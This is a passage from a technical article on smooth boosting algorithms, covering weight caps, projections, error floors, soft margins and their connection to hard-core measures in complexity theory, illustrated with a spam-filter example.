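2. Run the weak learner on the distribution that the weights induce.
3. Multiply the weight of every example that the rule got right by 1 − γ, and leave the other weights alone.
4. Multiply all weights by one common factor and cut any result above 1 down to 1. Use the smallest factor, at least 1, that brings the density back to κ.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.
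6. Output a simple majority vote of all the rules.

Step 4 is the projection. Suppose ten emails have the weights below after an update and κ is 50%, so the weights should add up to 5.

| Number of emails | Weight before | Weight × 1.25, cut at 1 | Weight × 1.5, cut at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| **Total** | **4** | **4.5** | **5** |

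The weights total 4 and must total 5. The first two emails are already at the maximum weight of 1, so they contribute 2 whatever the factor. The other eight have a combined weight of 2 and must reach 3, so the factor is 3/2. A factor of 5/4 would be enough only if all ten weights could rise. The projection lowers each of the first two emails' share of the distribution from 1/4 to 1/5, which is exactly the cap.

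Kale describes the same operation on probabilities, which sets the k largest to the cap and rescales the rest so that the total is 1. Here k is the smallest number that leaves no probability above the cap. In this example k = 0 fails, and so does k = 1, because the second email would rise to about 27%. With k = 2 the probabilities are 20%, 20%, 15%, 15%, four of 6% and two of 3%, as before.

The required factor has no upper limit in general. If four of ten emails have a weight of 1, one has 0.001 and the other five have 0, reaching a total of 5 takes a factor of 1,000. Between two rounds of the booster, however, the factor is limited because one round multiplies each weight by at least 1 − γ. Multiplying everything by 1/(1 − γ) is therefore always enough to restore the density. For γ = 0.1, the factor is never more than about 1.11.

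The projection is the closest measure to the updated one among all measures with density at least κ, where distance is relative entropy (in a form that allows totals other than 1). Barak and colleagues prove this by considering small changes in weight. Adding a little weight to an example increases the distance at a rate equal to the logarithm of the factor by which its weight has already risen. Raising every weight by the same factor therefore makes up a shortfall with the smallest increase in distance. The exceptions are the examples that reach 1, whose weights have risen by less but cannot rise further.

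### Why projection restores AdaBoost's pace

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after T rounds the majority vote is wrong on a set E containing at least a fraction κ of the emails. The uniform distribution on E is smooth with density κ. The proof tracks the relative entropy of this distribution to the booster's distribution. The booster's distribution starts uniform over all the emails, so the relative entropy is initially at most ln(1/κ), or about 1.61 for κ = 20%.

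With γ = 0.1, each round takes 10% off the weight of every email the rule gets right. Those emails hold at least 60% of the weight, so the total falls by at least 6%. The vote gets every email in E wrong, so each of them loses weight in at most half of the rounds. Before the projections, the logarithm of such an email's share of the weight therefore rises by an average of at least −ln(0.94) + ½ ln(0.9) ≈ 0.0092 per round. The relative entropy falls by the same amount.

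The projections don't undo this progress. Lev Bregman proved in 1967 that projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to any member of that set, and the smooth distributions form a convex set that includes the uniform distribution on E. Relative entropy can't be negative, so from a starting value of 1.61 it can keep falling for at most 175 rounds. After that, no such set E can exist.

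The published bounds are larger because they use simpler inequalities and cover extra features. For general γ, the fall per round is at least γ²/2, which gives 2 ln(1/κ)/γ² rounds, or about 322. Barak and colleagues allow for errors in the projection, which doubles the count to about 645. Kale's bound of 8 ln(1/κ)/γ², about 1,290 rounds, also guarantees a margin of γ/4. Kale measures margins on a scale half as wide as Servedio's, so this is γ/2 on Servedio's scale, almost the same as SmoothBoost's margin.

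At κ = 20%, then, Kale's proved bound is worse than SmoothBoost's 1,054. But Kale's bound grows more slowly as κ shrinks, and with γ = 0.1 the two cross at a κ of about 13%. At κ = 1%, Kale's bound is about 3,700 and SmoothBoost's is about 21,000.

The remaining gap to AdaBoost comes mostly from the cautious update, not the cap. If each correct prediction multiplies an example's weight by 2/3, which is AdaBoost's ratio for an error of 0.4, the total weight falls by at least 20% per round. The relative entropy then falls by at least −ln(0.8) + ½ ln(2/3), or about 0.020, per round, so a relative entropy of 1.61 is used up within 79 rounds. With exact projections, a capped booster can therefore match the guarantee of an uncapped one.

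In their work on circuits, Klivans and Servedio had earlier combined a cap with few rounds by composing two boosters, which produces a majority vote over majority votes. Kale's version needs only one booster and outputs a simple majority vote. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) likewise states that an algorithm derived from that of Barak and colleagues uses the optimal number of rounds and outputs a simple majority.

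### Projecting by sampling, and projecting lazily

For 1,000 emails, the exact projection can be computed by sorting a short list. Barak and colleagues wanted a booster that also runs on all 2ⁿ inputs of a Boolean function, which are too many to list when n is 100, so they search for the scaling factor instead. To test a candidate factor, they draw inputs at random, scale and cap their weights, and use the average to estimate the density. If the estimate is too low, they try a larger factor, and if it is too high, a smaller one. The search is short because the factor lies between 1 and 1/(1 − γ).

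The booster stores only the list of rules and the factor from each round, and computes an input's weight from these when needed. The number of samples grows as 1/(κγ⁴) and doesn't depend on the size of the domain. It is still about 800,000 for κ = 20% and γ = 0.1, so sampling makes sense only for very large domains.

Cutting weights at 1 after every round, as projection does, makes them depend on the order of the rounds as well as the number of right answers. The cut discards any excess above 1, so the weight of an email that has been at the cap for ten rounds normally falls as soon as a rule gets it right. SmoothBoost would lower that weight only after eleven right answers. Because order matters under projection, recomputing the weights from the list of rules means repeating every earlier projection.

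Bun and colleagues wanted a booster with differential privacy, a guarantee that replacing one person's record barely changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. The cap helps because it limits how much one record can influence any run of the weak learner, but repeated projections within a round would have ruined the privacy guarantee. Their LazyBregBoost computes the weights from the rules alone and projects only once per round. They prove that it still needs only the optimal number of rounds, up to a constant factor.

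### Boosters that adapt to the weak learner

SmoothBoost, Impagliazzo's procedure and the projection methods all use γ in their updates, so the user has to know it. If the user sets γ too high, the weak learner may fail to find a rule with that advantage, and the proof that the algorithm stops no longer applies. Setting it too low wastes rounds. For κ = 20%, SmoothBoost's bound is about 280 rounds with γ = 0.2, but a user who enters 0.1 gets a bound of 1,054 even if every rule has an advantage of 0.2.

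AdaBoost and MadaBoost avoid this by adjusting each update to the rule's measured error, although MadaBoost's proof doesn't cover a rising advantage. *Optimally-Smooth Adaptive Boosting and Application to Agnostic Learning* (Gavinsky, 2003) claims to present the first booster that is both smooth and adaptive. It also combines boosters into a "tandem" whose number of rounds has the lowest possible order in both γ and κ, and whose cap is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The tandem matched AdaBoost's order of rounds four years before Kale's booster did, but its cap is slightly looser and its construction more complicated. Gavinsky points out that it can replace a non-adaptive smooth booster in existing applications without requiring more resources.

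### QuantumBoost

The other recent improvements reduce the time per round but require a quantum computer. SmoothBoost must add up all m weights in every round to check the density. *Improved Quantum Boosting* (2020), by Izdebski and de Wolf, replaces this sum with a quantum estimate. The running time then grows with the square root of m instead of m, but depends more heavily on 1/γ.

QuantumBoost (Abbas and colleagues, 2025) changes the algorithm of Barak and colleagues in three ways and removes its explicit dependence on m. First, it stores only the rules and the scaling factors, and computes weights on demand. Second, it uses quantum routines to estimate the density and draw examples. These take on the order of 1/√κ steps, compared with 1/κ for ordinary sampling, so 10 instead of 100 at a density of 1%. Third, it projects only once every 1/γ rounds. For γ = 0.1, that is every tenth round,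 and about 644 rounds, including 64 projections, are enough for κ = 20%.

Abbas and colleagues call this "lazy" projection and believe they are the first to use it in boosting. Bun and colleagues had used the term in 2020 for a different method, which projects in every round but computes each update from the unprojected weights.

Skipping projections also loosens the cap. Between projections the weights can only fall, so none exceeds 1, but their average can fall below κ. For γ = 0.1 there are up to nine updates between projections, each lowering the total weight by at most 10%, so the density stays above about 0.39κ. An example's share of the total weight can therefore be at most about 2.6 times the stated cap. As γ shrinks, this factor approaches e, about 2.7. A user who needs a strict cap can set a higher κ to compensate, if the resulting error is acceptable.

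How much time QuantumBoost saves depends on the weak learner. Abbas and colleagues give its total time as W/(√κγ⁴), where W is the time for one run of the weak learner, leaving out logarithmic factors. They put the projection method on an ordinary computer at W/(κγ²), plus terms for reweighting and projecting that don't involve W. For κ = 1% and γ = 0.1, the formulas give 100,000W for QuantumBoost and 10,000W plus the other terms for the projection method. QuantumBoost is faster there only if those other terms are large enough to outweigh the difference. Its W term is smaller only when κ is below γ⁴, which is 0.01% here.

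It also assumes a memory that a quantum circuit can query in superposition with almost no overhead. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is controversial, because such a memory is very hard to build on today's noisy hardware.

### The boosters compared

The table gives the proved bounds on the number of rounds, with their values at κ = 20% and γ = 0.1. "Strict" means that no example's probability ever exceeds 1/(κm).

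| Booster | Cap | Proved rounds | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | none | ln(1/κ)/(2γ²) | 81 | weighted majority |
| Impagliazzo's procedure | strict | order of 1/(κ²γ²) | 2,500 × a constant | simple majority |
| MadaBoost (milder variant) | strict | 2/(κγ²), if the advantage never rises | 1,000 | weighted majority |
| SmoothBoost | strict | 2/(κγ²√(1 − γ)) | 1,054 | sign of the plain average, with a margin above γ/(2 + γ) on all but a fraction κ |
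| Gavinsky's tandem | best possible up to logarithmic factors | order of ln(1/κ)/γ² | 161 × a constant | combined output of the boosters in the tandem |
| Kale's projection method | strict | 8 ln(1/κ)/γ² | 1,290 | plain average, with a margin of at least γ/2 on all but a fraction κ |
| Barak and colleagues' version | strict | 4 ln(1/κ)/γ² | 645 | simple majority |
| QuantumBoost | up to e times looser between projections | 4 ln(1/κ)/γ² | 644 | simple majority |

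## How much error a cap must leave

SmoothBoost with κ = 5% guarantees a training error below 5%. A better booster can guarantee a lower error under the same cap, but not zero, because the weak learner can meet its guarantee even if every weak rule misclassifies the same group of examples, provided the group is small enough.

### Blind sets

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 emails belong to a new scam that imitates bank notices. Every rule that the weak learner can produce lets all 20 through and labels the other 980 correctly. With κ = 5%, no email can hold more than 2% of the weight, so the 20 scam emails hold at most 40%. Each rule is therefore at least 60% accurate under any weighting that obeys the cap. The weak learner thus meets its guarantee of γ = 0.1, and it can return the same rule in every round. A vote among such rules lets all 20 scam emails through, so the error stays at 2% no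 matter how long the booster runs.

In general, suppose every weak rule is wrong on all of a set B, which holds a fraction β of the examples, and right everywhere else. A smooth distribution gives B at most β/κ of the weight, so every rule has an advantage of at least 1/2 − β/κ, which is at least γ whenever β is at most κ(1/2 − γ). **Therefore, no booster that keeps the cap can guarantee an error below κ(1/2 − γ)**, apart from rounding to a whole number of examples.

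A better way of combining the rules would not help. If the weak learner returns the same rule every time, the booster has a single yes/no answer for each email. It can follow that answer, reverse it, or ignore it and give every email the same label. Following it leaves an error of 2%, and reversing it gives 98%. (The booster could also memorise the 20 emails, but that would do nothing for new ones.)

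After one round, AdaBoost would have put half of the weight on the 20 scam emails. The weak learner would then have had to find a rule that catches some of them, or fail.

The error floor depends on the weak learner's promised advantage γ as well as on the cap. The floor approaches zero as γ approaches 1/2, when the weak learner is nearly perfect on every smooth distribution, and it approaches κ/2 as γ approaches zero. Servedio had shown by a different argument, based on known limits on learning with corrupted data, that SmoothBoost's cap is the best possible up to a constant factor.

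### The best vote under a cap

The weak learner's guarantee also implies that a good vote exists. If, for every distribution of density κ, some weak rule has an advantage of at least γ, then some weighted vote has an average margin of at least 2γ over the κ fraction of examples where it does worst. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer (2009) prove this in *On the Equivalence of Weak Learnability and Linear Separability*, and show that no vote can exceed the largest 2γ for which this condition holds.

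The result follows from a game that *Key Agreement from Weak Bit Agreement* (Holenstein, 2004) describes in terms of circuits. One player picks 50 of the 1,000 emails, and the other picks a weak rule. The rule's score is its average over the 50 emails, counting 1 for each it gets right and −1 for each it gets wrong. Both players may choose at random. A random choice of 50 emails amounts to a smooth distribution with κ = 5%, because every such distribution is a mixture of 50-email sets. A random choice of rule amounts to a weighted vote, and the vote's margin on an email is the average score of the randomly chosen rule on that email.

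With γ = 0.1, the promise means that for any strategy the email player announces in advance, some rule scores at least 0.2 against it. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, neither player gains from knowing the other's strategy first if both can randomise. The rule player therefore has one random strategy that scores at least 0.2 against every set of 50 emails, including the 50 on which the corresponding vote does worst.

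Those 50 margins add up to at least 10. Each email adds at most 1 to the total if the vote gets it right and nothing positive if the vote gets it wrong, so the vote must get at least ten of the 50 right. It also gets the other 950 right, because none of their margins can be lower than the average of the worst 50, which is at least 0.2. The vote is therefore wrong on at most 40 of the 1,000 emails, or 4%. In general, the error is at most κ(1 − 2γ).

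Shalev-Shwartz and Singer also describe the two extremes. If the set contains only one email, the theorem concerns the smallest margin on any example, as in ordinary boosting. If the set contains all 1,000 emails, only the uniform distribution is permitted. The single best weak rule then does as well as any vote, and no boosting takes place.

### Why the bounds differ by a factor of two

With κ = 5% and γ = 0.1, the blind set forces an error of 2%, while the minimax argument guarantees only that the error is at most 4%. The second figure is exactly twice the first for every κ and γ. The gap arises because different combinations of margins can average 0.2 over the worst 50 emails.

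| The worst 50 emails | Total margin | Average | Mistakes, counting ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 unanimously wrong, 30 unanimously right | −20 + 30 = 10 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 40 tied, 10 unanimously right | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0.2 | 40 |

Two rules are enough to produce the ties. Both classify 960 emails correctly. The other 40 are half spam and half legitimate, but one rule labels them all spam and the other labels them all legitimate. These 40 emails hold at most 80% of the weight, and one of the two rules is right on at least half of that weight, so its weighted error is at most 40%. The promise therefore holds, but an even vote between the rules ties on all 40 emails.

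Tossing a coin for each tie would lower the expected number of mistakes to 20, which matches the floor. Holenstein's construction extends this idea to every vote. Let φ be the largest margin among the worst κ fraction of the examples, and let the lead for spam be the share of votes for spam minus the share for legitimate. If the lead is at least φ, the answer is spam, and if it is −φ or lower, the answer is legitimate. In between, the answer is random, and the chance of "spam" rises linearly from 0 at −φ to 1 at φ, so it is 1/2 at a tie.

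Outside the worst κ fraction, every margin is at least φ, so the answer is always right. Inside it, an email with margin r gets the right answer with probability at least 1/2 + r/(2φ). The margins there average at least 2γ and φ is at most 1, so the average chance of a right answer is at least 1/2 + γ. The expected error is therefore at most κ(1/2 − γ), which equals the floor. Holenstein uses only a positive average margin, which gives an error below κ/2.

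The random rule can be replaced by a fixed one. Drawing one cut-off at random between −φ and φ, and calling an email spam if the lead exceeds it, gives each email the same chance of each answer as the random rule does. The average error over all the cut-offs is at most the floor, so at least one fixed cut-off has error no higher than that. The resulting rule is still a vote, but its threshold can be something other than half. In the example with ties, a rule that calls an email spam when at least 45% of the vote is for spam makes 20 mistakes.

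Noarov and Roth find the same factor in the opposite direction, when they turn a probability forecast into a fixed answer by thresholding it at 1/2. This can at most double the error, because any email the fixed answer gets wrong already had at least a 50% chance of a wrong answer when the answer was drawn at random from the forecast.

### Removing the factor inside the booster

*Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* removes most of the gap with a "balancing" step. As in SmoothBoost, every email that the current prediction gets wrong has a weight of 1. The booster also tests the reverse of its current prediction as a weak rule. If the emails it gets wrong have noticeably more than half of the total weight, the reverse has an advantage, and the booster mixes in a little of it. This pulls every email's score towards zero and gives some weight back to the emails that the prediction gets right.

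When the booster stops, the misclassified examples hold at most about half of the total weight, so the error is at most about half of the density. The booster can therefore reach an error of ε without raising any example's weight above about 1/(2ε) times its original share. At κ = 5%, the error is at most about 2.5%. This bound matches the floor when γ is close to zero and is half a percentage point above it when γ = 0.1.

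Holenstein's result about circuits passes the same check. If no circuit of a given size has an error below δ, there is a hard-core measure of density 2δ for smaller circuits, twice what Impagliazzo had obtained. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, point out that the density cannot be higher in general, because a function that is right everywhere outside the measure and no better than guessing on it has an error of half the density.

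The table compares the error bounds for γ = 0.1.

| Density κ | Floor, κ(1/2 − γ) | Best vote with the bar at half, κ(1 − 2γ) | SmoothBoost, κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 16% | 20% |
| 5% | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1% |

For a target error of 2%, SmoothBoost's guarantee requires κ = 2%, which lets a single email out of 1,000 hold up to 5% of the total weight. A method that reached the lowest error possible under a cap could use κ = 5% instead, which would limit that email to 2% of the weight.

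### The cap as a soft margin

Warmuth, Glocer and Rätsch, in *Boosting Algorithms for Maximizing the Soft Margin*, show what the cap allows a vote to do. A hard margin is a target that the vote must reach on every example, while a soft margin lets the vote fall short on some examples for a penalty. The vote's score is the target minus 1/K times the total shortfall, where K = κm, or 50 in the running example. The aim is to choose the vote and target that maximize this score.

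In the scam example, the 980 ordinary emails have a margin of 1 and the 20 scam emails have a margin of −1. With a target of 1, each scam email falls short by 2. The total shortfall is 40, the fee is 40/50 = 0.8, and the score is 0.2.

Raising the target by 0.01 adds 0.01 to this score and subtracts 0.01/50 for every email below the target, so the score rises as long as fewer than 50 emails fall short. At the best target, the score equals the average margin over the worst 50 emails. Maximising the soft margin is therefore the same problem as finding the best vote in the minimax game.

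The example weights are the variables of that problem's dual. At the optimum, an email's weight is the rate at which the objective would improve if the target for that email were lowered. Shortfall is penalized at 1/K per unit, so no weight can exceed 1/K, which is the cap. Emails above the target have zero weight, and emails below it have exactly the capped weight, however wrong the vote is. A hard margin allows no shortfall, so a single email's weight can rise to 1.

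In this sense, the cap allows the vote to get some examples wrong. Moving one email from a tie to a unanimous mistake lowers the score by 1/50, or 0.02. The best vote includes such a mistake whenever it raises the rest of the score by more than 0.02.

The minimax theorem proves that the best vote exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Warmuth and colleagues' SoftBoost comes within any chosen distance d of the average margin that the weak learner guarantees, in at most about 2 ln(1/κ)/d² rounds. For κ = 5% and d = 0.1, that is about 600 rounds. In one of their experiments, SmoothBoost also came close to the largest soft margin, though far more slowly, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

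### When giving up helps

Bad examples are the clearest reason to accept some error. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer consider a collection that contains the same email twice, once labelled spam and once legitimate. Every rule gets exactly one of the two right, so no rule has an advantage when each copy holds half of the weight. This one contradiction violates the assumption AdaBoost needs, that for every weighting some rule has an advantage. With κ = 5%, the pair can hold at most 4% of the weight, and rules can still have an advantage because of how they do on the rest.

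They also show how to set the cap when the number of bad examples is roughly known. If some vote has a margin of at least g on all but b examples, setting K to at least 2b(1 + g)/g ensures that the best vote has a margin of at least g/2 on all but K examples. For ten bad emails and g = 0.2, the smallest such K is 120. K has to be much larger than the number of bad emails because one unanimous mistake can cancel the margins of five good emails.

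Warmuth and colleagues tested the effect on artificial data with 10% of the labels flipped. They expected a κ below 10% to do badly, since the vote then cannot ignore all of the flipped examples and may fit chance patterns instead. The error on new cases behaved as they expected, levelling off at larger values of κ. It rose again when κ was very large and the vote ignored examples too readily.

SoftBoost had a lower average error than AdaBoost on eight of ten standard datasets, each split 100 times into training and test cases. The error fell from 27.9% to 24.4% on a diabetes dataset and from 13.3% to 11.1% on an artificial dataset called Banana. It rose from 4.4% to 4.9% on thyroid data and from 22.8% to 23.0% on Titanic passengers. Several of the differences are small compared with the variation between splits, but the overall pattern favours the soft margin. Warmuth and colleagues chose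 the cap separately for each dataset by cross-validation, so these results don't show that a single fixed cap would do as well.

### When giving up harms

The scam emails have correct labels and may be the emails that matter most, yet a filter that misses all of them is still 98% accurate. Zhai and colleagues make the general point that a model with good average accuracy can fail on a class with few examples or on an under-represented demographic group. The cap limits the total weight on such a group exactly as it limits the total weight on 20 wrong labels, because the limit depends only on the number of examples.

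Randomising, as Zhai and colleagues do, limits the error only on groups that make up at least a fraction κ of the data, here 50 emails. Even if the average error on every group of 50 is at most 40%, a group of 20 can have an error of 100%, because 30 correctly classified emails bring the average over 50 down to 40%.

Lowering κ to 1% shrinks the largest possible blind set from 20 emails to four, but it also lets four mislabelled emails hold 40% of the weight. If someone knows which emails matter, a better remedy is to count those more than once. Counting each scam email twice makes them 40 of 1,020 entries, which can hold up to 78% of the weight at κ = 5%. With that much weight on the scam emails, a rule that misses all of them has too high a weighted error to meet the weak learner's guarantee. The weak learner must then return a rule that catches some of them, if it can find one.

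If nobody knows in advance whether the labels are wrong or the cases are merely rare, a person can read the emails whose weights are at the cap to check. These include the emails that the best soft-margin vote leaves short of its target margin.

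## From smooth boosting to dense hard-core measures

A smooth booster works as long as its weak learner keeps finding rules with advantage γ. If no such rule exists for one of the booster's distributions, the booster cannot continue, and every weak rule does little better than guessing on the corresponding measure. Such a measure is called a hard-core measure, and the booster's cap on example weights guarantees that it is dense.

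### Impagliazzo's result

In Impagliazzo's setting, the weak rules are circuits and the examples are all 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates. A yes/no function f is δ-hard for size s if every circuit with at most s gates gets f wrong on at least a fraction δ of these strings.

Kumar (2025), in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, points out that for any one circuit, it is easy to find a set on which the circuit is right exactly half the time. The set consists of the circuit's mistakes and equally many inputs that it gets right, and has a density of at least 2δ. But another circuit may do well on this set, because different circuits may err on different inputs. Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma states that if f is δ-hard for size s, then for any γ there is a single measure of density at least δ on which every circuit of some smaller size s′ has an accuracy of at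 most 1/2 + γ.

Impagliazzo used the lemma to give a new proof of Andrew Yao's XOR lemma, which turns a mildly hard function f into a very hard one. The new function takes, say, 100 independent inputs and outputs whether f is "yes" on an odd number of them. Suppose f has a hard-core measure M of density 5%, and each input x counts as hard-core with probability M(x). The chance that none of the 100 inputs is hard-core is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Otherwise, a small circuit can do little better than random guessing on at least one of f's values, and therefore on the combined answer.

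### Running the booster until it fails

The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that every measure of density at least δ has a circuit of size s′ with an accuracy above 1/2 + γ.
2. Run a smooth booster with κ = δ on all 2ⁿ inputs. Whenever it needs a weak rule, give it the circuit that step 1 promises.
3. After T rounds the booster has a majority vote with an error below δ.
4. The vote is itself a circuit. It consists of T circuits of size s′ and a few gates per circuit to count the votes. If the total is at most s, this contradicts the assumption that f is δ-hard for size s.

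So the assumption in step 1 is false, and some measure of density at least δ is hard for every circuit of size s′. The booster reaches such a measure if it receives a good circuit whenever one exists. The measure is dense enough because the cap prevents a smooth booster from running its weak learner on a measure of density below κ.

Suppose a function on 40-bit inputs, of which there are about 1.1 trillion, is 5%-hard for circuits of a million gates, and let γ = 0.1. Because nobody has to run the booster, it can use exact projections and AdaBoost's larger steps, and about 150 rounds are enough. Dividing the million gates among 150 circuits allows about 6,600 gates for each, so there is a measure of density 5% on which no circuit of 6,600 gates is more than 60% accurate.

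Klivans and Servedio generalized this argument into a theorem that any booster gives a version of the hard-core lemma. The booster's cap determines the density, and the circuit size shrinks by a factor roughly proportional to the number of rounds. The table omits constant factors in the sizes.

| Proof | Density of the measure | Circuit size s′ |
|---|---|---|
| Impagliazzo's procedure (1995) | δ | δ²γ²s |
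| Noam Nisan's proof, which Impagliazzo reported (1995) | δ | γ²s/ln(1/(γδ)) |
| Freund's boost-by-majority, as analysed by Klivans and Servedio (1999) | order of δ² | γ²s/ln(1/δ) |
| Klivans and Servedio's two combined boosters (1999) | order of δ/ln(1/δ) | γ²s/ln(1/δ) |
| Barak and colleagues (2009) | δ | γ²s/ln(1/δ) |

The argument so far proves only that the measure exists. The circuits in step 2 may be impossible to find efficiently. Cryptographers often need a "uniform" version, in which one algorithm works for every input length. Holenstein proved the first full version, and Barak and colleagues simplified it. Their algorithm takes any algorithm that can find a circuit with advantage γ for any measure of density δ, and uses it to build a circuit with error at most δ.

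### Why AdaBoost would prove much less

Klivans and Servedio credit Schapire with first pointing out that any boosting algorithm implies the existence of a hard distribution. If the circuits always had an advantage of 0.1, AdaBoost too would bring the error below 5% within about 150 rounds, so it must reach a distribution on which they don't have that advantage. But that distribution may concentrate on a tiny fraction of the inputs.

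If the weighted error is 0.4 in each round, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of an input that every circuit gets wrong by 1.25 per round, or by about 70,000 over 50 rounds. By then, 16 million of the 1.1 trillion inputs could hold almost all the weight. A circuit of 6,600 gates cannot store 16 million answers, so AdaBoost may find no circuit accurate enough on those inputs to continue.

Such a sparse measure exists even for functions that are almost trivial. Suppose a function outputs "no" everywhere except on 16 million inputs, where coin tosses determine its output. A circuit that always outputs "no" is right on more than 99.998% of all inputs. There are fewer than e²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ circuits of 6,600 gates, and each matches at least 60% of the 16 million coin tosses with probability below e⁻³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Some outcome of the tosses therefore keeps every such circuit below 60% on those inputs.

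A hard distribution without a density guarantee thus gives almost no information about how hard a function is on typical inputs. It is also a poor basis for Yao's construction, which at a density of one in 70,000 would need about 360,000 inputs instead of 100 to reduce the chance that none is hard-core to 0.6%.

### From a measure to a set

A measure M can give an input a fractional weight, such as 0.3, so we turn it into a set by including each input x independently with probability M(x). In the running example, the set will contain about 55 billion inputs, or 5% of the total.

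Any one circuit's accuracy on such a large random set is almost certain to be close to its accuracy under the measure. If its accuracy is at most 60% under the measure, the chance that it exceeds 70% on the set is below e to the power of minus 100 million. There are fewer than e²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ circuits, so even multiplying by their number leaves a negligible chance that any of them exceeds 70%. Therefore, there is a set on which no circuit exceeds 70% accuracy. Klivans and Servedio give Impagliazzo's general statement, in which the set is at least as dense as the measure and the advantage at most doubles, from γ to 2γ.

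The argument needs a large domain. On a set of only 50 inputs, a fixed circuit can easily do well by chance, and there are so many circuits that at least one will.

### Why the density can double

In the proof above, we use the booster to get a vote with an error below κ, but the same booster can achieve a lower error. Holenstein showed that if the vote's average margin over the worst κ fraction of inputs is positive, some cut-off other than half gives an error below κ/2. We can therefore run the booster with κ = 2δ and still get a contradiction.

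In the running example, κ becomes 10%. If every measure of that density had a circuit with an advantage of 0.1, the average margin over the worst 10% would be positive after about 115 rounds. The right cut-off would then bring the error below 5%, which is impossible. So there is a hard-core measure of density 10% on which no circuit of up to about 8,500 gates has an advantage of 0.1. The density is twice what it was before, and the circuits are slightly larger because the looser requirement on the vote takes fewer rounds to meet.

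Holenstein's own version loses more in circuit size. Kumar gives the remaining size as on the order of γ²s/n, where n is the number of input bits. In *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026) state the lemma with a density of 2δ and a vote among only about ln(1/δ)/γ² circuits.

The density cannot be much higher than 2δ in general. Suppose some circuit of 8,500 gates errs on exactly 5% of the inputs. For its accuracy under the measure to be as low as 60%, those inputs must hold at least 40% of the weight. Because the weight of each input is capped, this is possible only if the density is at most 12.5%. As γ approaches zero, this limit falls to 10%, which is 2δ.

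Gopalan and colleagues reinterpret the measure as a way of adding noise. They leave the inputs unchanged, keep each correct answer f(x) with probability M(x), and otherwise replace it with a coin toss. The resulting answers look almost like coin tosses to every small circuit. The density is the share of answers kept, so a harder function needs less noise to look random to these circuits.

This also shows directly that a function with a dense hard-core measure is hard. With a density of 10%, coin tosses replace 90% of the answers, and half of the tosses are wrong, so the noise changes 45% of the answers. Any small circuit disagrees with about 50% of the noisy answers. The noise accounts for at most 45 percentage points of that, so the circuit disagrees with at least about 5% of the original answers.

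Gopalan and colleagues trace the factor of two to the difference between a vote's error rate and its hinge loss, which is the amount by which the margin falls short of 1. The hinge loss is 0 for a unanimous right answer, 1 for a tie and 2 for a unanimous wrong answer. Following a voter picked at random gives a wrong answer with probability half the hinge loss. They prove that the lowest average hinge loss any weighted combination of circuits can reach, with a small penalty for large coefficients, equals the highest possible density of a hard-core measure. If no vote, whatever its cut-off, has an error below 5%, then no combination has a hinge loss below 10%, and a hard-core measure of density 10% exists.

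The lemma does not carry over unchanged to functions with more than two answers. Suppose a program sorts emails into spam, newsletters and personal mail, and simple rules can always rule out one of the three but can only guess between the other two. Every rule then errs half the time, so the task is hard. But no measure of positive density makes the three answers look equally likely, because one can always be excluded. Gopalan and colleagues handle such cases with uneven noise. In this example, the noise would keep each answer two thirds of the time and otherwise switch it to the excluded one, which makes all three equally likely.

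### Why the circuits get smaller

In the example, a function that is hard for circuits of a million gates has a hard-core measure for circuits of 8,500 gates. The loss in circuit size grows quickly as γ shrinks. At γ = 1%, the booster needs about 11,500 rounds, which leaves about 80 gates per circuit.

The boosting proof cannot avoid this, because it builds one large circuit out of many small ones. Freund proved that every booster must combine on the order of ln(1/δ)/γ² rules, so Klivans and Servedio concluded that this method could not improve on their circuit size. Chi-Jen Lu, Shi-Chun Tsai and Hsin-Lung Wu later showed that every "strongly black-box" proof loses a factor of γ². Luca Trevisan asked whether the loss is inherent to circuits or only a limitation of the proofs.

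Blanc and colleagues showed that the hard-core theorem's loss in circuit size is unavoidable. For any γ and any large enough s, there is a function that every circuit of size s gets wrong on at least 1% of inputs, yet on every set of constant density, some circuit with on the order of γ²s gates computes the function with advantage γ.

### The majority example

Their proof starts with a simpler kind of rule, which reads only some of the input bits but can compute any function of the bits it reads. The function to predict is the majority of k bits, and a rule's size is the number of bits it reads.

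The best rule that reads k/2 of the bits answers with their majority. It is wrong when the unread half has a larger majority for the opposite value. The two halves have the same distribution, so the unread half has the larger majority about half of the time, and in half of those cases that majority is for the opposite value. The rule is therefore wrong about 25% of the time, so for large k, no rule that reads k/2 bits reaches 80% accuracy.

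Consider a rule that reads a single bit and outputs it. Let the lead on an input be the number of bits that agree with the majority minus the number that disagree. On any input, a randomly chosen one of the k bits agrees with the majority with probability 1/2 + lead/(2k). So on any set of inputs, at least one bit has accuracy at least 1/2 + (average lead)/(2k).

A set that is hard for all the single-bit rules must consist of inputs with very small leads. But any particular lead occurs on at most a fraction of order 1/√k of the inputs, so a set of constant density must include many inputs with leads of order √k. The hardest set of a given density consists of the most evenly split inputs. The table shows the result for k = 10,000.

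| Density of the set | Average lead on the most evenly split inputs | Accuracy of a single bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 50.40% |
| 50% | 32 | 50.16% |
| 10% | 6 | 50.03% |

These advantages shrink only as 1/√k. If γ is a suitable constant divided by √k, the majority function is hard for rules that read k/2 bits, but no set of the given density is hard-core even for rules that read one bit. The size of the rules has dropped from k/2 bits to one, a factor of order 1/γ².

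### From bits to circuits

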